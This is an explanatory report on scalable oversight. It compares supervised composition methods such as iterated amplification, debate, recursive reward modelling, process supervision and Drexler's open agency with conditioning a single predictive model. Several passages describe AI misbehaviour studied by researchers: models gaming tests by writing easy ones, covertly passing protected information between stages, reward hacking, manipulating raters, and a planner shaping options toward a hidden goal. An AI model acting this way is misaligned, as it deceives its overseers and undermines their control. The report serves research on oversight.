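# Two approaches to scalable oversight: composing supervised components and conditioning a single model

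## What are the two approaches, and what problem do they address?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too hard, too long or too fast for people to check directly. It arises in training, when someone has to supply the labels, ratings or rewards a system learns from, and in use, when someone has to decide whether to rely on its output. Both are much harder when the supervisor cannot judge the whole output.

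Researchers have proposed two broad approaches to this problem. Composition builds a system from components, each with its own task and supervision. A component can be a single call to a model, a model with a fixed role, or a person. Conditioning starts with one model that can already produce a wide range of behaviour, and uses a prompt, training data or a reward to select part of that range.

### Why direct checking fails

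In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) give a widely used definition of scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. They want supervision that stays reliable when a model knows things its supervisors do not, or acts to mislead them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) defines the problem more narrowly as giving accurate training supervision on tasks too complex for people to understand and verify.

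Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sort tasks by where the training signal comes from. In Go, a program can compute who won. For labelling images or driving a car, a person can demonstrate the task or judge an attempt. Setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network is, in their phrase, "beyond human scale", because no single person can do the work or take in enough of it to judge someone else's attempt. Developers could wait several years and look at economic growth, but a system learns very slowly from feedback like that. They therefore tend to substitute a measure they can get quickly, such as user satisfaction in place of long-term benefit. A system that optimises hard for the substitute may learn to keep up false appearances or to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

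Outputs are also hard to check when they are long or require narrow expertise, even if some human could check each claim. *DeepFact* (2026), a study of the accuracy of AI-written research reports, describes a pilot in which annotators tried to verify such reports against the literature. A PhD-level annotator who specialised in reinforcement learning for language models worked more slowly and made more errors on a report about retrieval-augmented generation, another area of language-model research, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. Some claims could take hours each to check, and the study concludes that checking every claim is infeasible at scale.

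Human supervision also scales badly when an agent, a model that takes actions with tools, works faster than a person can review (*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, 2026). In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that the volume of AI output may overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts could not follow. They cite company reports that AI writes 75% or more of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he "barely" looks at raw code any more. Selsam's remark is anecdotal, but their analysis of leading open-source AI projects found more code and fewer human review comments per line.

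If supervisors cannot judge a model's answers, it is hard to tell whether a method of oversight works. Bowman and colleagues test one way to find out, called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The experimenter picks a task on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable answers out of the model without expert help, and the experimenter has experts score the results at the end or checks them against an answer key. In the trial, participants chatted with an unreliable assistant while answering 100 questions from each of two tests. MMLU is a set of exam questions, and QuALITY asks about stories of about 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit in this trial. With the assistant, participants beat the model alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36.

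The results are encouraging, but the tests were small. Each had five participants, and the researchers excluded one from each group who had done far too well unaided for the design to make sense, so the results rest on four people per test. Plain chat is also a baseline, simpler than the protocols researchers have designed for scalable oversight. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a frontier laboratory using those protocols in production.

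### One report, made in two ways

Suppose a health ministry wants a report on whether to require folic acid in flour, with 400 claims from medical studies. At an hour per claim, one person would need ten 40-hour weeks to check them all, and would have to know nutrition, epidemiology and statistics.

In the composed version, one component splits the question into subquestions about which studies exist, what doses they tested and what harms they found. Other components each read a single study and fill in a short form with its sample size, dose and effect. A separate component compares every form with the text of the study, and a person redoes a random sample by hand. The last component writes the paragraphs, and each factual sentence must cite a form that passed the comparison. A person or a component checks each small job, although no one reads everything.

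Commercial systems are already built roughly this way. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans the research and hands subtasks to several subagents, which search in parallel and report back. The lead agent then decides whether more research is needed. When it has enough information, a citation agent matches the claims to their sources. Each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. When the instructions were vague, one subagent researched the 2021 car chip shortage while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

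Anthropic built this system to make research better and faster. For grading, it settled on a single model call that scored outputs for accuracy, completeness and quality of sources, and it used human testers to catch what the grader missed. Composition as a method of oversight therefore requires supervising the parts as well as dividing the work.

The conditioned version depends on how developers make a language model, which happens in stages:

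- **Pretraining** trains a model on a very large body of text to predict each next token, a word or piece of a word, from the ones before. To do this well across news, fiction, arguments and scientific papers, the model has to pick up a great deal about the world and about the people who write. The result can continue a careful document or a careless one, depending on how the text begins.
- **Fine-tuning** continues training on a smaller, chosen set of data. A developer might fine-tune on a few thousand well-sourced reports, so that the model writes in that way without a long prompt.
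- **Reinforcement learning from human feedback**, or RLHF, starts from people's judgments of the model's outputs. Developers usually train a second model to predict those judgments, and then train the first to produce outputs that the second scores highly. They often add a KL penalty, a cost for moving the model's output distribution away from the original model's.

A pretrained model assigns a probability P(x) to each text x. Conditioning on a property C means sampling from P(x | C), which keeps only the texts with that property and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. With a prompt, C is "the text begins with these words". *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) uses "conditioning" for any method that produces such a distribution. It includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, because a developer can use training data or a reward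 to specify a property that would be awkward to put in a prompt.

So the ministry might give one model the opening pages of a report from a national public health institute, with a title page, rules for including studies, and a statement that two reviewers checked every figure. The model then writes what would probably come next in such a document. The reviewers don't have to exist, because the statement is there to make careful writing the most likely continuation.

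OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) describes a product closer to what the ministry could buy. A version of the o3 model searches the web for 5 to 30 minutes and writes a cited report. OpenAI trained it end to end with reinforcement learning on hard browsing and reasoning tasks, and according to OpenAI's safety documentation, another model graded the responses against known answers or written rubrics. Grading the response is outcome supervision, which judges only the result, whereas process supervision judges the steps that led to it. At launch, OpenAI warned that the model could invent facts or confuse rumour with authoritative information, and that it often failed to convey its uncertainty. It is an open question whether a model still counts as a conditioned predictor after this much reinforcement learning, and OpenAI doesn't claim that it does.

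### Where the claim to safety comes from

The case for composition depends on both the checks on the parts and the rules that join them. In the flour report, the comparison with the study is meant to catch a wrong dose, and the rule on citations is meant to catch a sentence with no study behind it. The rules matter as much as the checks, because even a perfect check on every form would miss a study that no component searched for. Anthropic had a related engineering problem when small changes to its lead agent unpredictably altered the subagents' behaviour. Its engineers concluded that they had to understand patterns of interaction as well as individual agents.

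If the model predicts what a careful institute would write, and the prompt or training picks out that institute, then conditioning should produce a report with the institute's virtues without anyone specifying them one by one. But the model might have learned something other than prediction, or the prompt might equally well fit a careless author who copies the institute's style.

These two failures roughly follow a distinction from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Outer alignment is the match between the training objective and what developers want. Inner alignment is the match between the training objective and the objective, if any, that the trained model pursues. In the paper's toy example, an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to reach doors or to reach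 red things, and nobody could tell which from its behaviour until it met a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors.

The original definition of inner alignment concerns models that search internally for outputs that serve some objective. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues broaden the terms "inner alignment" and "outer alignment" to cover predictors. Inner alignment there means getting a model that really is a predictor, and outer alignment means finding something safe and useful to ask it for. They expect inner alignment to be easier for predictors than for other kinds of model, because prediction is a simple objective. Many composition proposals mainly address outer alignment. Breaking a task into pieces that people can judge improves the training signal, but each component is still a trained model and could have learned the wrong objective, such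 as finding red things when its developers wanted it to find doors.

### Why counting model calls does not separate them

Both approaches can involve many model calls, so the number of calls doesn't distinguish them. In the running example, OpenAI's report writer searches, reads and changes course over a long series of steps, but its training treated the whole series as one performance. Anthropic's composed system also uses conditioned models as its components, since its agents all come from one family of models and differ largely in their prompts.

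One model can also fill every role. In debate, as Bowman and colleagues describe it, a single model plays both sides of an argument in turn while a person judges. Distillation, which trains one model to reproduce the output of a slower process or a larger system, can also turn a composed system into a single model. Iterated amplification, for instance, trains a model on answers that a person reached with the help of several copies of that model. Christiano and colleagues state that training discards the division into subquestions, and that the final model may solve the task in a totally different way. A ministry could distil its checked, form-by-form system into one fast model. That model would have learned from checked answers, but nobody would have checked its internal steps.

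The two approaches are better distinguished by what is supervised. Under composition, people or checkers they trust can examine the pieces of work and how they fit together. Under conditioning, the developer tries to make sure that the model produces the whole work as the right kind of author would.

### The main proposals

The composition family is the larger one, and its methods differ in where they place the burden of checking. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* contrasts three of them: in debate, a person judges competing explanations; in recursive reward modelling, learned evaluators do part of the judging; and process reward models need supervision at intermediate steps.

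| Family | Proposal | Basic idea |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | Iterated amplification | A person answers hard questions with help from copies of a model, which then learns from the answers |
| Composition | Debate | A model argues both sides of a question and a person judges the arguments |
| Composition | Market-making | One debater looks for arguments that most change a judge's predicted belief |
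| Composition | Recursive reward modelling | Models that people have already supervised help them to evaluate further models |
| Composition | Process supervision | People or learned graders judge each step of the reasoning |
| Composition | Open agency model | AI services with separate roles take the place of one general agent |
| Conditioning | Conditioning Predictive Models | Prompts and other conditions steer a predictive model towards the work of capable humans |
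| Conditioning | RLHF with a KL penalty | A reward shifts the model towards outputs that people approve of, while the penalty keeps it near the original |
| Conditioning | Decision transformers | A model predicts its reward before its output, so that a user can ask for a chosen level of reward |

Process supervision is the hardest to classify. It often grades reasoning that a single model wrote as one continuous text, and the grades can be used as a reward to condition that same model. This report groups it with the composition methods because it judges the reasoning step by step.

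## How can a task be divided so that people can supervise every part?

Most composition proposals depend on factored cognition. *Factored Cognition* (2018), by the non-profit Ought, defines this as breaking sophisticated learning and reasoning tasks into many small and mostly independent ones. The flour report was easy to divide, but it isn't obvious that other hard problems are. Ought presented factored cognition as a research question about thinking, and said more would be needed before it amounted to a way of making AI safe.

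### People consulting copies of themselves

Ought's design gives each person a workspace containing one question. The person can write notes, ask subquestions or reply. A different person answers each subquestion in a separate workspace, with no context beyond what the subquestion contains. Each person works for at most about 15 minutes, so no one can build up a private understanding of the problem over days. People can communicate only through written questions and answers, which a supervisor can read. A book or a database won't fit into a question, so people can pass pointers to large objects and open only the part they need.

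Suppose each person asks five subquestions, and the tree extends four levels below the original question. This tree has 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 workspaces. At 15 minutes each, they take about 195 hours, or nearly five working weeks for one person. In general, a tree with b subquestions per person and depth d has (b^(d+1) − 1)/(b − 1) workspaces. With five subquestions per person, a tree of depth ten would need over 12 million workspaces.

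*Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) describes the limiting case. HCH is a recursive acronym for the title. A person answers a question with access to a machine that answers exactly as that person would if they had the machine too. The person is in effect consulting copies of themselves, who consult further copies, without end. Paul Christiano called this the most precise definition he had of a person's "enlightened judgment", though he acknowledged that it had plenty of problems. Replacing the person with a model's prediction of what the person would say gives a version that a computer could run, but he suspected that it would be less capable than the model doing the predicting.

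A commenter on the essay, cousin_it, pointed out that many machines could fit the definition, because it requires only that the machine's answers match what the person would say after consulting it. For example, a strange machine might always return a message so persuasive that anyone who read it would repeat it word for word. A finite tree avoids this problem because the people at the bottom answer without help.

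In principle, people in such a tree of workspaces can carry out any algorithm, since they can follow a program's instructions one step at a time. Ought concluded that if the tree fails on a problem a person could solve with more time, the reason must be that people working in short stretches couldn't come up with the right procedure. It expected the most trouble with problems that people normally solve by learning. For example, someone who reaches the middle of a mathematics textbook has built up concepts and hunches by doing hundreds of easier exercises. People who each work for fifteen minutes would have to write all of that down for each other.

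### Training one model to do the work of the tree

A deep tree needs an impractical number of people even if a model does most of the work. If a model took over 90% of those 12 million workspaces, 1.2 million would still need a person. Ought's solution was to replace whole subtrees with a model trained to give the answer that the subtree would have given.

Iterated amplification, the method that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed in 2018, does this without ever building the large tree. It starts with a person H and an untrained model X, and adds a second model H′ that learns to imitate the person, so that the person doesn't have to take part in every example. Four processes run in parallel:

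1. H receives a question and asks X a subquestion. H reads X's answer, asks another subquestion, and after a fixed number of these writes a final answer. The system stores the whole transcript.
2. H′ trains on the transcripts to predict what H does at each point, both the subquestions and the final answers.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help. The system stores each question with its final answer.
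4. X trains on these pairs to give the final answer directly.

Steps 1 and 3 are amplification, because a person or an imitator using several copies of X does better than X alone. Step 4 is distillation.

At first X answers at random, so H can rely only on their own knowledge. X learns to copy H's answers to easy questions. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones, X learns those answers too, and the process repeats. If each round of training were perfect and H always asked five subquestions, X would match one unaided person after the first round and a person with five helpers after the second. After the fifth it would match the tree of 781, although H would never have called X more than five times to answer a question.

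Christiano and colleagues tested this on five toy tasks, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the person. In one, the model receives a permutation σ, a rule that rearranges up to 64 elements, and must find where an element x lands after the rule is applied k times. The algorithm splits the question using σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)), with one extra step when the number of steps is odd. For 20 steps, the first subquestion is where x lands after 10, and the second is where that element lands after 10 more.

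X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. It also needed far less outside supervision. The researchers called the decomposition algorithm 6,000 to 24,000 times per task, whereas supervised learning used tens of millions of examples. This is decent evidence that the training is stable, which wasn't guaranteed because the model learns from a target that depends on the model itself. As Christiano and colleagues say, the experiments provide no evidence that people can decompose messy real problems, since each toy task came with a decomposition that was known to work.

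Even here, errors built up a little with depth, because a parent answer needs several correct subanswers. If a parent needs five, and each is independently right 99% of the time, the parent will be right about 95% of the time. One level higher, answers will be right about 78% of the time. Further training can correct some of these errors, but only if the overseer notices that a subanswer is wrong.

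The final product is one network, so the supervised structure is gone once the model is in use, which is a serious disadvantage for oversight. Ought noted that the network couldn't learn the tree's steps one by one anyway, because the full tree is too large to write out. Christiano and colleagues consider the loss of structure an advantage for performance, since solving the parts of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than considering the whole problem at once.

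One response is to use the amplified system to oversee the model as well as to train it. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to mean a human answering questions with access to a model M. It describes a variant in which M trains to imitate Amp(M), and Amp(M) also oversees M at intervals as the target changes. Ought expected that the overseer would need adversarial training and tools for examining the network's internals. Both suggestions add a second kind of supervision, which depends on how well people can understand a trained network.

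### Dividing the evaluation and leaving the work whole

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed a related method that divides the evaluation of the work rather than the work itself. Ordinary reward modelling, like RLHF, trains an agent against a model of the user's judgments. In recursive reward modelling, the user first trains an agent A₁ this way on a task they can judge alone. A₁ then helps them judge A₂'s work, A₂ helps with A₃'s, and so on, up to tasks whose results the user could not have judged unaided.

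The main example is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading and assessing a whole novel for every piece of feedback would take the user far too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace character development and assess the prose. Each assistant has a narrower job than the agent that writes the novel, and the user trains the assistants with reward modelling too.

The method assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. This is plausible for novels and research papers, but less so for a yes-or-no answer, which may be as hard to check as to find. Leike and colleagues argue that the assumption holds in that case too if the user also asks for an explanation.

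The case for recursive reward modelling draws on an analogy from complexity theory. In plain reward modelling, the agent proposes x and the user checks a property φ(x), which resembles solving ∃x φ(x). For example, finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can take exponential time with known methods, but anyone can check a proposed trip quickly. One level of recursion corresponds to ∃x ∀y φ(x, y): agent A₂ proposes x, agent A₁ responds with y, and the user judges x with y in view. Each further level adds a quantifier, so a simple human check could in theory settle much harder questions. The analogy assumes that the agents perform their roles well, which training doesn't guarantee.

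Leike and colleagues call their proposal an instance of iterated amplification, with reward modelling in place of imitation. This difference matters for oversight because the novelist works however it likes and the user judges only the novel. This is outcome supervision with better-equipped judges, so the evaluation has to cover everything the user cares about. If no assistant checks whether the flour report left out relevant studies, the agent that writes it might learn to omit the inconvenient ones. Leike and colleagues suggest asking one agent to divide up the evaluation and another to look for aspects it has missed. They leave open whether mistakes by early agents grow larger in later ones. If the errors stay bounded, one could argue step by step that the whole series is safe, as in a proof by induction.

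### OpenAI's book summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI tried a mixture of the two methods on a task that does take people a long time. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, they trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. Labellers took over 12 hours on average to read a book and more than an hour to summarise it. The total was over 50 times as long as one of the small tasks the researchers divided the work into.

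A fixed program divided each book into passages of about 600 tokens, or around 200 passages for a typical book. The model summarised each passage, then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book, usually after three rounds of combining. Its input also included summaries of earlier parts of the book, for context.

Labellers supervised one small task at a time. They wrote example summaries, which the model learned to imitate, and then chose between pairs of summaries the model had written. These choices provided the training signal for RLHF with a KL penalty. Each task had its own reward, which was not passed on to other tasks.

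For the final test, the researchers used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were published too late to appear in the training data. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and over 15% got a 5. Labellers sometimes gave human summaries these scores too. On average, the model's summaries were still much worse than the human ones. They often read like lists of events, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir left out that he became president.

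Whole-book summaries scored significantly lower than the model's work on any of the individual tasks, partly because of how labellers judged the parts. They compared each summary with the text the model had been given. Above the lowest level, that text consisted of other summaries, so a faithful summary of a mistaken summary could get full marks. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let labellers consult the original book, but their models could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, and the change would have made the labellers' work harder.

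Other errors came from dividing the book. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model had only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also worry about love or resentment that builds up through dozens of small details. Each detail may be too minor for a chapter summary, so every labeller could approve of leaving it out, and the final summary would miss the book's main theme.

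More supervision near the top of the tree didn't fix this. A model trained only on the first group of passages and on combining them did about as well as one trained on the full tree. The last full-tree model was also noticeably worse than the one before it. The researchers suspected several causes, including poor inputs at the higher levels, but couldn't explain the drop.

They never distilled the tree into one model, so a reader who doubted a claim could trace it through the summaries to the original passage. The experiment therefore shows composition in use better than iterated amplification would. But it is five years old, and current models can read a whole novel at once without dividing it. The main reason to divide the task now is that human supervisors are limited in what they can check.

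### Judging the steps

In a 2022 post, Ought argued that developers should supervise the process by which a system reaches its results, and avoid training on the results where they can. One reason is that the results of long-range tasks, such as 30-year forecasts, come too late to train on. People already trust work of this sort when they understand the process behind it. Engineers had no record of similar telescopes to go on when they built the James Webb Space Telescope, but they expected it to work because they understood its modules and the plan for unfolding it.

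Ought gives the example of a literature review on iron supplements. The reviewer clarifies the question, searches for papers, and checks that each one studied similar people, was a randomised trial and has an acceptable risk of bias. The answer uses only the studies that pass. A person can demonstrate or judge each step, even if it takes years to learn whether the final advice was right.

The rest of the argument is about gaming, the risk that a system trained on its overall results learns to manipulate whatever measures them. If developers instead train each component to do its own job well, by standards they understand, the system has no overall score to exploit.

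Dividing a system into components doesn't guarantee that people can supervise each one. MuZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi, has separate networks for representing a position, predicting how it will change and choosing a move. But its developers trained the networks together to maximise reward, so the part that resembles a model of the game may not describe the game in a way that a person would recognise.

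Ought acknowledged the main weakness of its position, which is that training all the parts of a system together for any single metric can almost always improve the system on that metric. How much performance a divided system loses is an empirical question. Ought hoped that advanced systems might include a component that would reject any change that blurred the roles of the others. A commenter on the forum version of Ought's post asked why the people maintaining a system would ever add such a rule when they are under pressure to improve results. I think the commenter was right about incentives, and the way reasoning models have developed since then mostly supports the objection.

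### What the experiments found

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task. The study used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems where human annotators found at least one wrong step in the solution.

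Some models learned by imitating human-written solutions, which counts as process supervision because it covers every step. Others learned only from whether their final answers were right. The researchers also trained reward models to score solutions. Outcome-trained reward models learned from final answers, and process-trained ones learned from annotators who marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. At test time, each system wrote 96 solutions to a problem and used a reward model to choose among them.

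| How the model learned | Reward model that chose the solution | Trace error | Final-answer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Outcome-trained | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome-trained | 4.4% | 14.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Process-trained | 3.5% | 14.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on outcome-trained scores | Outcome-trained | 5.5% | 13.8% |
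| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on outcome-trained scores | Outcome-trained | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on process-trained scores | Process-trained | 3.8% | 12.9% |

Training on final answers gave almost as many right answers as imitation, but the reasoning behind them was faulty nearly three times as often. Someone who checked only the answers would have missed most of the difference. The trace figures are noisy, however, and the 12.4% would be 2.1% if both annotators had to object to a step, or 22.8% if only one did.

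Surprisingly, the outcome-trained reward model's scores agreed more closely with the annotators' judgments of the steps than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. A plausible reason is that in simple arithmetic the easiest way to predict whether an answer is right is to check the steps. Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect may be specific to this dataset, and one shouldn't expect it where bad arguments often lead to popular conclusions.

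On harder problems, process labels also improved the answers. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps of solutions to competition mathematics problems. When choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem, a process-trained reward model picked a correct one for 78.2% of the test problems, against 72.4% for an outcome-trained model. This result and the one from 2022 concern mathematics problems with known answers, where outcome supervision was available, whereas Ought's argument was mainly about tasks without known answers.

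*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested the claim about gaming more directly. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an early action for what happens later, so an agent can learn a multi-step plan whose purpose no supervisor sees. MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") rewards each step only for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgment of whether it is a good step to take. The overseer may consider the step's future effects, but the agent gets no reward for what actually happens later.

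In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write easy tests that its code could pass. In another, a model that reviewed loan applications in stages learned to covertly pass information about a protected characteristic from one stage to the next. MONA prevented the multi-step strategy in both experiments and in a simple grid-based game. However, an agent trained with MONA can't discover a good long plan if the overseer doesn't recognize the value of its early steps. MONA also doesn't stop an agent from exploiting a flaw within a single step.

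Developers of the largest reasoning models have mostly rewarded final answers instead of individual steps. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. It found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to decide whether a given step was correct, since automatic labels were unreliable and human labels didn't scale. Using a learned judge of steps also encouraged reward hacking, in which the model finds outputs that score well without being good, and retraining the judge complicated the pipeline. The company instead used simple rules to check final answers and format. It objected to using process reward models as the reward in large-scale training, but acknowledged that they can help rank finished answers.

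Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on results that a program can check, remains the main way to train reasoning models in 2026. The model writes out its reasoning, but the reward depends largely on whether the answer is right or the code passes its tests. People can still check the reasoning for problems, provided it stays legible and reflects what the model is doing. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor.

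### Dividing the supervision among specialists

All of these methods need someone who can judge a whole piece of the task, however small. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, consider tasks that don't break into such pieces and that no single expert can solve. They divide the supervision instead of the task. For example, a cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be able to say confidently that the problem isn't the heart.

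Their method applies to multiple-choice questions with K options, where each option belongs to one specialist's field. For each question, the researchers pick a specialist at random and ask only whether that specialist's option is the answer. A yes gives an ordinary label, and a no gives what they call a complementary label, which only rules out that option.

A pile of such refusals is enough to estimate how accurate a model is. A right answer always avoids the option that the specialist ruled out. A wrong answer hits it with probability 1/(K − 1), because the ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of the wrong ones. If q is the share of questions on which the model avoids the ruled-out option, its accuracy is therefore

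A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four options, a model that avoids the ruled-out option 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. A complementary label, which rules out one option, carries less information than an ordinary label, which gives the correct answer, so the estimate needs more of them. Yin and colleagues show that matching the precision of n ordinary labels takes n(1 + (K − 2)/A) complementary labels, where K is the number of options and A is the model's accuracy. For this model, that is about 386 complementary labels in place of 100 ordinary ones.

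They tested the method on existing benchmarks, including medical and financial questions. They also used the estimated accuracy to improve systems of AI agents automatically, which raised performance. The method avoids the problem in the *Pride and Prejudice* example because every specialist sees the whole question. But it works best for scoring a model over many questions, since with four options a single refusal exposes a wrong answer only a third of the time. It also needs a list of options that is sure to contain the right one, and a reliable specialist for each option. The health ministry could use it to compare models on diagnostic questions before buying one, but not to check a report on flour, which doesn't come with a list of possible answers.

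## Can AI services with separate roles replace one general agent?

Iterated amplification divides up a question, and recursive reward modelling divides up the work of judging an answer. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed dividing advanced AI itself into separate services. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he argued that AI could match and then exceed people at every task without anyone building a single agent that does them all. He called this model Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS).

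A service performs a bounded task with bounded resources. A translation system may need to know a lot about the world, but its job ends when it returns the translation. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who discussed the report with Drexler at length, summarizes the proposal in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). Each service would concentrate on its current task and ignore effects on the distant future. Services could combine to do larger jobs, and some would do AI research, usually with people involved, so that the collection could supply new services for new tasks. The collection as a whole would then have general ability, and no component would need to rewrite itself or pursue a long-term goal.

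Much of the older worry about superintelligence concerns an agent that maximises a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. Almost any goal would give such an agent reason to seek power. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function. Drexler pointed out that the theorem covers single agents and need not hold for a group whose members compete and criticise each other. He is right, but this doesn't show that any particular group will be safe. A set of services working for one owner towards one target could still behave much like a single agent.

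Drexler's 2019 report described many specialised systems. Language models turned out to be general, and Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that they made general agents look easier to build than he had thought. His later version therefore separates the roles and lets any system fill them.

### One decision in an open agency

In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), Drexler contrasts two ways of organising AI for large tasks. A unitary agent both plans and acts to achieve its own goals. An open agency divides planning, judging, acting and monitoring among different components, and people make the important choices.

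Suppose the health ministry has its report on folic acid and now has to decide what to do. In an open agency, the decision might go like this:

1. Officials write a prompt that states the goal (fewer birth defects linked to low folate), a budget of $20 million and a limit of three years.
2. Several generative models propose a dozen plans. Some add folic acid to all flour, some only to white flour, and some offer free supplements instead.
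3. Other models evaluate the plans. One estimates the cost to mills, another looks for people whom a plan might harm, and a third attacks the assumptions behind the forecasts. Most plans go no further.
4. The minister chooses a plan, with AI advisers to explain the options and their problems, or sends all of them back.
5. Separate agents carry out small steps. One drafts the regulation, and another orders supplies for a six-month trial at ten mills. Each has a budget and a deadline, and stops when its task is done.
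6. Monitoring systems test the flour, follow the spending and report to officials, who revise the plan before more mills join.

A model that proposes a plan with a hidden purpose can't carry it out. It has to get the plan past critics and a person, and then rely on other systems that work from the written text. Drexler compares the two arrangements on four points:

| | Unitary agent | Open agency |
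|---|---|---|
| Goals | Internal to the agent, and may include gaining power | People supply them as prompts |
| Plans | Internal, possibly unreadable and in effect secret | Models write competing plans, and independent evaluators help people select one |
| Actions | The agent acts, possibly to overcome opposition | Various agents take small steps within set limits |
| Control | People confront a powerful and possibly deceptive agent | Independent monitoring guides revisions to the plan |

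The difference in goals matters for corrigibility, which is how readily a system lets people correct it. An agent with a fixed goal may resist attempts to change it. A planning model that receives its goal in a prompt has no obvious reason to resist, because the next prompt will contain a different goal. The difference in plans helps with supervision, much as process supervision does for reasoning, because a plan has to be written in a form that another component can follow. Drexler admits that people may not always understand the plan, but a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection.

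Drexler doesn't recommend dividing every task among separate services. Playing a board game or driving a car requires fast decisions by one system, and a single agent may do such narrow jobs efficiently and without much danger. Building a factory or developing a drug is different because people already divide that work among planners, managers and auditors. Drexler thinks merging these jobs into one opaque process would be costly and wouldn't really make the work simpler.

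Readers of the proposal asked what it added to simply giving an organisation AI tools. Drexler largely accepts the comparison. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he describes human organisations as today's superhuman entities and says that upgrading them with AI tends to lead towards agencies of this kind. The more ambitious claim is that the pattern still works when the components are far more capable than the people in charge. One reader doubted this even for components that are individually well behaved, because the organisation would still contain unintended pressures, such as pressure on each part to seek a larger budget.

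### A general agent inside one of the services

Ngo sums up his objection to CAIS as a trade-off. Individual services become harder to make safe as they become more powerful, but weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a starker version of this argument in 2022, in an imagined dialogue with Drexler that he warned might misrepresent Drexler's views. If developers split AI into services, he expects that either the services will miss "the heart of intelligence" and won't matter much, or one of them will contain enough general intelligence to pose the whole alignment problem. Soares expects that AI capabilities will at some point suddenly extend to many new domains, but that the good behaviour produced by training will not. A service that went through this change could become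 dangerous whatever role it had been given.

For example, suppose that the planning model in the flour example is much better at planning than anyone who checks its work, and that it has acquired a goal of its own. Among many plans that look equally good to the critics, it could propose the one that also serves its goal, so the minister would be choosing from a list that the planner had shaped.

Ngo doubted that weaker services could compete, partly because many complex tasks don't separate cleanly. While writing his comments, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that had built up through conversations and reading and kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would hold that understanding while another did the writing. He also expected a modular system to lose out if people must specify each module's role, or even be able to understand it, because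 training can find better internal divisions than people can. Finally, people use the same mental faculties for most of their tasks, so he thought it would be more efficient to build those faculties once, in a single system that could learn new tasks quickly.

Ngo was largely right about the technology on this last point, since developers now train general models and adapt them to many jobs. But the open agency model allows for that. Drexler says that dividing the labour doesn't require dividing the competence, and that arbitrarily capable models could fill any or all of the roles. A general model that translates a contract is still doing a bounded task. So there is less reason now than in 2019 to fear that useful services would be too weak to matter.

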